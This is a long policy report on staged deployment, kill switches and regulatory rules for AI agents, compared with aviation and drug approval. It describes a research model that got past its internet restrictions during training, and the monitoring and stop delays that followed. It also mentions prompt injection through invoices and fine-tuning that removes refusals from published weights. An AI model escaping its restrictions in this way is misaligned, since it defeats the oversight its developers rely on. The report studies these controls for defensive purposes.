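A better test of the monitors came on 20 September, when a research model in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and people were unsure whether to stop it themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

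On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts, and a job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered the job to stop, the request fails. The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output.

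OpenAI put the check in the few systems that run the models because every experiment has to get its model output from them. Researchers constantly write and change the code for their experiments, and a mistake in that code could disable a stop button inside it.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that decision. Control Room could have carried out the automatic stop more reliably, but it would not have determined whether the job should stop. A job's other software may also keep running without the model, including programs an agent has already started. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many false alarms have led to a stop.

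Control Room covers research only. OpenAI's public products run on more centralised systems that already had a way to withdraw a model. The expected number of failures before a halt is the number of tasks per day, times the failure rate, times the delay in days. With 10 million tasks a day and three failures per 10,000 tasks, a 30-minute delay leads to about 60 failures. In a first stage with 1% of the traffic, the same delay leads to fewer than one. A small stage therefore reduces the harm done while people decide whether to halt, even if it is too small to prove much about the system.

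### Slow harm and unusual early users

Some harm takes longer to appear than any reasonable stage lasts. If the office agent pays a duplicate invoice, the firm may not notice until it closes its accounts at the end of the quarter, which the month's wait in stage 2 would miss. A programming agent may write code with a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. The developer can wait longer or look for the cause directly, for example by having experts inspect the code, but adding users won't make the harm appear sooner.

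Early users also tend to differ from later ones. OpenAI's employees know its models well and have little reason to attack them. The first customers for deep research paid $200 a month. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers, with government approval for each one, according to Punto Informatico's *Codex usato dal 97,9% dei dipendenti di OpenAI*. Choosing trusted customers makes the first stage safer but makes the evidence less useful for judging whether a public release is safe. Such a group probably includes few attackers, and few teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, whom a flattering model might harm most.

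A developer can partly address this by choosing some early users because they differ from the rest and setting a separate condition for each group. It can also pay people to attack the system during the early stages. Even then, the results show only how the system held up against those attackers in the time they had.

Fixing each fault as a stage reveals it may also leave the underlying cause in place, even as the count of known faults falls. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that gradual deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, and compares patching one symptom after another to "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI withdrew a misbehaving research model from internal use in 2026 and brought it back with better safeguards. Later trouble-free use is much stronger evidence of safety if OpenAI found the cause than if it only contained the symptoms.

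### Harm that nobody can reverse

Rolling back a deployment restores the system but doesn't undo harm already done. The firm can take the payments tool away from its agent in a minute, but it can't make a stranger forget what a leaked email contained. When harm can't be reversed, the firm has to either gather the evidence before the first stage or design that stage so the harm can't happen. For example, the office agent could write drafts for months without permission to send them.

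OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for the most dangerous abilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the five criteria for deciding which risks to prepare for. If a model reaches the framework's "High" level for one of those risks, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a deployment step that can't be reversed. After the July incident, OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible because it controlled them. Once a developer has put weights online, anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own computers. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, withdraw a permission or force anyone to install a fix.

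A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers for a few months. That would reveal common faults in ordinary use, but much less about what people can do with the weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safety classifier and fine-tune away many of the refusals, sometimes with as few as 100 harmless examples. Before publishing them, the developer would have to fine-tune the model in the same way and test what it can then do.

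## How do aviation and medicine authorise use on incomplete evidence?

British military aviation and American medicine both allow some products into use before the evidence is complete. They restrict that use, make somebody responsible for it and require later reviews. Over decades of fast drug approvals, the missing evidence has often arrived late, and it has sometimes shown that the drug does not work.

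### Two clearances for military aircraft

A British military aircraft normally flies under a Release To Service, a document that lists its permitted configurations and operating limits. Regulatory Article 1300 (RA 1300), which governs these documents, provides two clearances for aircraft or equipment that fall short of the normal requirements. Each clearance covers one of the two problems described earlier, too little evidence and too much risk.

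A Clearance with Limited Evidence is for cases where the full safety assessment is missing but the aircraft, on the balance of the available evidence, stays within its safety target. An Operational Emergency Clearance is for use that is likely to put lives at more risk than the target allows. The Military Aviation Authority's *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System* (2025), the consultation draft of the current rule, sets out who does what:

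| | Clearance with Limited Evidence | Operational Emergency Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares it | The Type Airworthiness Authority, which answers for the safety of the design | The Type Airworthiness Authority, which also analyses the extra risk |
| Who authorises it | The Release To Service Authority | The Release To Service Authority, once a duty holder has accepted the risk |
| Who enables it | Nobody has to, because crews can use it once it is in the Release To Service | The Operating Duty Holder, for a given activity and a defined period |
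| Permitted use | Any flying within the stated limits | Enemy action, other life-threatening emergencies, training for these, and trials or contingency planning |
| Review | At least every 12 months | At least every 12 months |
| Maximum life | Five years | None stated, apart from the period the duty holder sets |

The Operating Duty Holder is a senior commander who is personally responsible for the risk to life. An emergency clearance can remain unused in the aircraft's documents until this commander enables it for a named operation or trial. If there is no named operation, the commander must say why the forces need the clearance. Engineers can therefore analyse a risky configuration in advance, and the commander decides later whether a particular mission justifies the risk.

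The version history in the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014) dates Issue 9 of the rule to 28 November 2025. The Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment* (2025) classes Issue 9 as a minor change and lists only one revision to these clearances, a new definition of the emergency clearance. Under the draft definition, the judgement that risk is too high can rest on either a proper safety assessment or limited evidence, so an emergency clearance may cover a risk that is both high and poorly understood. The other requirements for the two clearances are the same as in Issue 8 of the Authority's *RA 1300*.

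The Military Aviation Authority introduced the five-year limit in an amendment, *NAA 15/34* (2015). It expects engineers to have the full evidence within that time but accepts that they may be unable to get it. In that case, they can apply to continue and must raise the overdue clearance with the aircraft's safety working group.

Other restrictions stop people from using limited evidence as a shortcut. A Clearance with Limited Evidence does not replace certification of the design, so engineers need a separate waiver to recommend a release before certification is complete. Flying an entire aircraft on limited evidence is unusual and requires the Defence Secretary's authorisation. Civilian operators of military aircraft can have this clearance under their own permits, but the Military Aviation Authority's *Military Permit To Fly (In-Service) Template* prohibits emergency clearances. In that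 system, only the military chain of command can accept a risk above the target.

Each Release To Service also contains a register of its special clearances. An entry states which aircraft, unit or operation the clearance covers, when it is next due for review and what will end it, such as a date or the fitting of a modification. Readers can therefore see which permissions still lack full evidence.

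### What the safety target means

The two clearances make sense only if engineers can tell roughly where the safety target lies. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1230* explains how aviation arrived at its figures. Accident records suggested that technical faults caused about one crash per 10 million flying hours. Regulators assumed that a large airliner has about 100 separate failure conditions that could each destroy it, which gives a limit for each one of

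10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour

or one in a billion. The benchmark for several classes of military aircraft is one in 100 million. The previous rule had a single target for the whole aircraft, less than one aircraft loss or death per million flying hours, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Instruction MAA/RI/2024/06* (2024).

Nobody could confirm a limit of one failure per billion flying hours by flying the aircraft, because by the rule of three that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead divide the limit among the aircraft's systems and argue that each one is reliable enough.

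RA 1230 accepts that engineers cannot assign software a predicted failure probability, so it has them follow certification standards for good design instead. These standards give engineers some basis for judging that an aircraft with unfinished tests is probably within its safety target. AI developers have no equally mature standard for building a language model.

The firm with the office email agent at least has a numerical limit of one leak in 10,000 drafts. With only 300 clean drafts, the agent should not get a Clearance with Limited Evidence. After 20,000 clean drafts, the firm would have a much better argument, because an agent that leaked at exactly the permitted rate would have only a 14% chance of producing that many without a leak. The firm wanted 30,000 drafts, but with 20,000 it could reasonably judge that the agent was probably within the limit.

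The other agent, which leaks in about one draft in 1,000, would need an Operational Emergency Clearance. It would not get one, because the clearance requires a life-threatening emergency and a backlog of unanswered email does not qualify.

### Fitted, switched on, but not relied on

RA 1300 also has categories between full clearance and a ban. "Installation only" means an aircraft can carry a piece of equipment but the crew must not operate it in flight. "Switch-on only" means the crew may operate it within stated limits, because it does not interfere with anything else, but must not depend on it.

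The firm could treat its payments tool the same way. In the first week, engineers would connect the tool without giving it access to the bank. The agent could prepare payments while staff kept processing every invoice themselves, and the firm would compare the results. This is stricter than having an employee approve the agent's work, because a busy employee may start to rely on the agent.

The rule's definition of "prohibited" is also worth copying. Under it, a use can be prohibited because the risk is too high or because engineers know too little to say how likely a severe hazard is. By that standard, having seen no problems would not be enough to let the agent handle the firm's merger documents.

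Finally, crews must be able to tell when they are reaching a limit, either from their displays or by following a standard procedure. A limit of $100 per payment meets that requirement, but "Use only for straightforward invoices" does not, because an invoice with planted instructions may look straightforward.

### Emergency use authorisation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved drug, vaccine or medical device during an emergency. The power comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The government first has to determine that there is a qualifying emergency or threat, and the health secretary has to declare that it justifies emergency authorisations. The FDA then applies four tests to each product:

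- The disease or other threat can cause serious or life-threatening harm.
- It is reasonable to believe, from all the available scientific evidence, that the product may be effective.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The second test is much easier to pass than the one for ordinary drug approval, which requires substantial evidence that the drug works. The FDA can compensate by limiting who may give the product and to whom. It also requires, as far as the emergency allows, that patients learn that the product is unapproved, what its risks are and that they have the right to refuse it.

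An emergency use authorisation has no standard expiry date. It ends when the health secretary ends the declaration behind it, but the FDA can revoke it earlier for safety reasons or if the product no longer meets the criteria for authorisation. On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after trial results showed that the drug was unlikely to work. The evidence arrived within 11 weeks because large trials were already under way.

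Wide use can reveal a harm that a trial is too small to measure, as happened with Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial before the FDA authorised it in February 2021. By 13 April, Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, and health officials knew of six recipients who had developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. They recommended a pause in the vaccine's use, which lasted ten days. At the rate known then, slightly under one case per million doses, the expected number of cases among 22,000 people was about 0.02.

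Officials could act after six cases because doctors recognised an unusual illness and had somewhere to report it. The pause also gave officials time to tell doctors how to treat the clots, since the usual treatment could make them worse. A firm may never find out that its AI agent has leaked a confidential sentence, so wider use would not necessarily provide the same warning.

Few urgent AI releases would pass the FDA's fourth test, that there is no adequate alternative, because the previous model is usually still available. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, by contrast, applies even when there is no emergency and the older model works well.

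### Changes approved in advance

Emergency authorisation helps with new products, but makers of medical AI more often want to update an existing one. Normally, they have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency clear authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker carry out specified future changes without a new application.

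Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a maker's plan for changing a device should have three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the update, and it includes the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

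Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The software moves suspicious images to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model for new brands of X-ray machine. For each brand, the company must test the model on 400 images of collapsed lungs not used in training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's detection rate must be at least 90%. The model must also pass a test for false alarms, and the company must repeat the tests for the older machines.

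The company retrains the model for a new brand, and the retrained model finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs. Its detection rate is 94%, with a lower limit of about 91%, so the company can release the update if it passes the other tests too. If the model had found 368, its detection rate would have been 92%, with a lower limit of about 89%. The company could not have released that version under the plan, even though the measured rate was above 90%.

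Suppose a hospital wants the software to clear normal-looking X-rays without a radiologist. This use is outside the plan, even though the company would not have to change the model. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the X-ray waits longer in the queue when a radiologist reads every image, but the patient may go home untreated if no radiologist checks it. The company would need a new FDA review because the device would have a different purpose and its mistakes would have different consequences.

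The law also guards against a series of small declines. Makers bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the newer one must match the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan. This resembles the earlier advice to compare each agent update with the last fully assessed version.

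These plans are fairly new, and there is little evidence yet on whether updates made under them have kept devices as safe as their makers predicted. Their main advantage is that the company sets the pass mark before it has a new model it wants to sell.

### Whether the missing evidence arrives

The best evidence on promises to finish the assessment later comes from accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

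Many of these trials are late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, the health department's inspector general (2022) counted 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval. Companies had not completed the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date.

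*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed cancer drugs long enough to see the trial results, counting each use of a drug separately. Of the 46 uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, 29 (63%) had since received regular approval, 10 (22%) had lost their approval, and 7 (15%) were still waiting for a final decision after more than five years.

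Confirmatory trials showed longer life or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 uses (43%), so at least nine of the 29 regular approvals lacked that evidence. The FDA had often accepted another substitute measure instead, such as the time before a tumour began to grow again.

*Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019), an older study, found even less evidence of longer survival. It looked at 93 uses that the FDA had approved between 1992 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer for 19, about a fifth. Some trials were unfinished and others were not designed to measure survival, so the other drugs had not necessarily failed.

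Withdrawing a drug does not prove that approving it early was a mistake either. Patients with a fatal cancer and no good treatment may reasonably accept a drug that has a fair chance of helping them, and withdrawing the drugs that fail is part of the scheme. It is much harder to defend leaving a drug on sale for years after the evidence has turned against it.

Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Results from its confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019. Among women given Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company contested the drug's withdrawal, and it stayed on the market until April 2023.

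Early approval can delay the evidence. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Most of the women in the Makena trial lived outside the United States. The company also has less reason to finish the trial quickly, because it is already selling the drug and a bad result could end those sales.

Congress responded in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Most of the approvals in these studies came before the new rules, so the figures do not measure how well the rules work.

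### What carries over to AI agents

Expiry dates would work well for AI tools, and software can enforce them better than a drug regulator can. A drug with accelerated approval stays on sale until somebody removes it, so a company can gain by delaying the evidence. The firm can set the payments tool's permission to lapse on 31 March unless someone renews it. If the evidence is late, the agent loses its access without anyone having to argue for removing it.

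Temporary permission should last a much shorter time for AI than in aviation. Five years may be reasonable for an aircraft that will fly for 30, but an AI company may replace a model within months. Evidence about an agent can also accumulate faster. The firm needs 3,000 invoices without a mistake, and a busy accounts department might process that many in a few weeks, so the firm would have little excuse for still relying on temporary permission a year later.

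A named owner is just as useful in an office. The head of accounts would be a good choice for the payments tool, because that person understands what a wrong payment costs and can stop the agent. The engineers who built the tool should describe the risk, and someone else should check their evidence before the head of accounts decides whether to accept the risk. In a very small firm, one person may fill two of these roles, but the person who wants the tool most should not be the only one to approve it.

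Limits on use also transfer easily to AI when something outside the model enforces them. For example, a bank can reject any payment over $100 that an AI agent attempts, whereas patients have to rely on their doctors to respect the limits of an emergency authorisation.

Approving changes in advance would help most with the small, frequent updates that now get little attention. The firm could decide that security fixes for its frozen plug-ins may be installed overnight if they come from a verified source, add no new permissions and pass a fixed set of tests. Connecting a new tool would always be outside the plan, and so would moving the agent from sales email to legal email, even if the code stayed the same.

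### What AI agents lack

An aircraft with a Clearance with Limited Evidence stays much the same while engineers collect the missing evidence, and a drug's molecule does not change during its confirmatory trial. But an agent's model, tools and instructions may all change before the firm has finished counting invoices, and each change can make some of the earlier results irrelevant. The firm can freeze the configuration for a few weeks if its suppliers allow it, but then it has to postpone improvements and some security fixes.

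The lung software has one narrow task with a right answer, so its maker can cover most of what matters with a short list of tests, which nobody can do for a general office agent. Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals on unrelated subjects, and the change would still pass a plan that tested only the intended improvement. Advance approval therefore suits a safety classifier or an ordinary software update much better than a fine-tune of the agent's main model.

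Aviation also has a long record of accidents, from which engineers have learned how aircraft tend to fail. They can still miss a hazard, as they did with the Nimrod's fuel pipes, but they start with a good list. People have used agents widely for only a few years, and some of the failures described earlier, such as 1,200 isolated agents sharing a message board, surprised the company running them.

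Equally good results under a temporary authorisation are weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than for a vaccine, partly because attackers can trigger an agent's rare failures on purpose. A vaccine's rare side effect will probably be just as rare next month in similar patients.

The FDA and the Military Aviation Authority can also refuse requests. A drug company can't authorise its own product for an emergency, and a squadron that wants new equipment can't write its own clearance. Some AI laws involve an outside authority, and the EU's AI Act has an emergency exemption, but probably nobody outside the firm will review its payments agent. Even if the firm copies the forms, signatures and expiry dates, it will still be judging its own evidence.

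## What do AI laws and company policies require when a system is changed or urgently needed?

The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change to a high-risk system, and it lets an authority permit urgent use before the assessment is finished. These rules will have little effect until December 2027. American state laws let developers decide whether to release a model but require the largest developers to publish what they know about the risks. Company policies mostly call for new tests when a model becomes more capable. Nearly all of these rules do not cover third-party plug-ins that a firm adds to an unchanged model.

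### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if only the current customer will use the modified system. In recruitment, education and most other listed areas, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body.

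A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through some examples for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project or commented on it.)

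In one example, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, because the system's purpose, data and abilities have all changed. The retailer made the change, so it becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it.

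Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the language model inside the system with a newer one. Any of these could alter who gets an interview. Schnurr wants official guidance to list which changes count and which do not. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises much of the Act, was still writing its guidelines. Schnurr's own proposed list of changes that can affect risk would suit AI agents well because it includes extra tools, rewritten instructions and replaced safeguards.

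The provider does not have to repeat every test, because the Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules in general, lets a manufacturer reuse test results for anything the modification does not affect. This is the change impact analysis described earlier, and here too it saves little work after a fine-tune.

### Changes fixed in advance

A provider can avoid some new assessments by describing its changes beforehand. For a system that continues to learn in use, Article 43 of the EU AI Act exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Other systems seem to get similar treatment, since a change planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. The United States has similar change plans for medical software, but the FDA reviews them, whereas the provider of a recruitment system writes its own plan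 and assesses itself against it.

Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess what later. A plan that only mentioned "improvements to the model" would exempt almost any change. Nobody knows yet whether the authorities will accept such plans.

A planned change to one system can still cause problems in others. Schnurr describes a hospital with four separately assessed AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model as planned, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate, but the other vendors validated their systems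 with the old estimates. The ward system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it and no single system has undergone a substantial modification. An agent whose tools feed information to one another has the same problem.

### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements, the first of which were due in August 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. There is little for a conformity assessment to check before those dates.

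A provider that put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without an assessment. The rules apply only if the design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

This gives providers a reason not to change old systems. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without an assessment, while a competitor's tool might need a full one if it were redesigned to remove a bias.

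### Urgent use before permission

Article 46 of the AI Act allows a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in its own country, to let an urgently needed high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The reason must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. A company's wish to launch before a competitor would not qualify. The permission is temporary, though the Act sets no maximum period, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

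Police and civil protection authorities can start using an AI system without prior permission, either in an urgent situation for exceptional reasons of public security or when somebody faces a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must request permission during the use or without undue delay afterwards.

Suppose a river floods a city at night, and the emergency services use an unassessed system to rank emergency calls, then apply for permission the next morning. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it produced. This wouldn't reverse decisions already made using the rankings, such as sending the only free boat to the wrong street.

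If the authority grants permission, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. The permission stands unless one of them objects within 15 days, in which case the Commission decides whether the permission was justified.

Under the exemption, the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The exemption resembles British aviation's Clearance with Limited Evidence in this respect, but it has no equivalent of the Operational Emergency Clearance, which allows risks above the safety target. In the flood, however, the emergency services could use the system for hours before anyone had judged whether it complied.

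A company can instead test a high-risk system in real conditions under Article 60, for up to six months with a possible six-month extension. The authority must approve the test plan, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That last condition would rule out testing an agent by letting it send confidential email.

Schnurr points out that general-purpose models seem to have no such route. Developers often give an unreleased version to a random sample of users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update whose responses were flattering. It is unclear whether this counts as research before release, which the Act exempts, or as a release that needs a finished assessment.

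### The EU code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which underlie most agents. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful of these models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which roughly means risks of large-scale harm. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

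A signatory to the code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and must give the AI Office a safety report by the time of release. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The extra time applies only to the report, so the code doesn't allow a company to release a model with an unfinished assessment, however urgent the release is. For comparison, the public cards for deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 16 or 17 business days after launch.

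The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples of changes that can undermine it include further training and access to additional tools. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the code and with California's law, shows how one developer applies these duties. OpenAI will update the report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, if the model's use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk, or after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It will not consider one necessary in any of these situations:

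- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria.

As described earlier, an urgent fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals while barely changing its capabilities. The first exception could miss this damage, because a developer that looked only at capabilities would conclude that no update was needed. The code also covers a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave, so a careful signatory would test refusals too. Under its framework, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, but it does not commit to running them.

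In the framework, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, which would help with later changes. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini wanted the same thing.

These duties rarely apply to a firm that adapts somebody else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the firm becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification takes a lot of computing power. The rough threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. An overnight fine-tune on 200 examples about payroll emails would use a tiny fraction of that.

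### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only the largest models reach. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

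California's law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. OpenAI lists its triggers for models that fall under the EU AI Act but gives no separate test for California.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company's voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable. The company can still weaken that promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

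A developer does not need permission to release a model early. Releasing it before the assessment is finished breaks the law only if the developer's framework prohibits this or the transparency report is missing or misleading.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban, leaving rules about what developers must publish but none about whether they may release a model.

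Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large developers. A model could change dozens of times between audits, but an auditor may be able to find out whether the developer did the retesting it promised, which is hard to tell from a published report.

The federal government can also use export controls to stop a release, whether or not a safety assessment is complete. It used them to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

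### Promises to the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

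The standards could specify when a changed model needs new tests, but the announced deadlines concern how the companies organise their safety work. A company that missed a deadline would not break any law, though it would be embarrassed and might displease the president.

### Retesting, urgency and competition in company policies

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company said in August 2026 it would rewrite. The 2025 version calls for new tests when an update makes a model unexpectedly more capable, or when a significant new feature means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI often updates models without fully retraining them, so it planned automated tests that could keep pace, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards,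 but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

The same policy contains the exception for competition mentioned earlier. It applies if the rival's high-risk model lacks comparable safeguards and adjusting OpenAI's own requirements doesn't increase overall risk. The second condition is easy to argue about, since a company under pressure can usually find reasons why one more model makes little difference. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is the document California can enforce, contains no such exception.

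Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to testing a model again after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3, published in February 2026, instead calls for a risk report every three to six months, with an extra explanation when a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report. In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back any model whose safeguards fell short, arguing that stopping would achieve little if less careful developers carried on.

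Anthropic's rule for the most severe jailbreaks, described earlier, is the clearest of the three companies' rules on urgent changes, but it sets only how quickly a fix should start.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment for the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. DeepMind says its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

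All three companies' policies therefore leave some room for competition, and they require reassessment mainly when a model gains new capabilities. This works better for more powerful models than for hurried repairs. If a fine-tune made a model slightly less careful but no more capable, a company could probably release it under any of these policies without a full reassessment.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

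OpenAI went further in guidelines it published on 28 September 2026, eight days after a research model got past its internet restrictions. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The safety case covers how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the run. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

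Under the guidelines, OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security hole. A run should also pause automatically when nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Of the rules in this section, these two come closest to withdrawing permission when the evidence for it fails.

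These rules would be very useful for products that people already use, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI reviews safety separately before each stage of deployment. The guidelines are also an early version, and everyone with a veto works for the company. They do seem to constrain OpenAI, which wrote in November that new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases.

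### One plug-in tested against each rule

Suppose the firm installs a free plug-in from a public catalogue so that its email agent can open web pages. The model stays the same. As described earlier, this gives the agent a new way to leak confidential text, so the old safety case no longer holds. Few of the rules would require anybody to notice:

| Rule | Status | Changes that need a new assessment | Who may allow use before it is complete | Does it cover the plug-in? |
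|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with requirements from December 2027 | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | A national authority, though police and civil protection can start first | Only if the agent does high-risk work |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Changes that materially undermine the reasons for accepting large-scale risks | Nobody, though the report itself can be late | Probably not, if a customer installs it |
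| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Law, in New York from January 2027 | Substantial modifications of a model call for a new report | The developer, within its own framework | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law from January 2027 | Annual audits from 2028, whatever has changed | The developer | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None announced | The developer | No |
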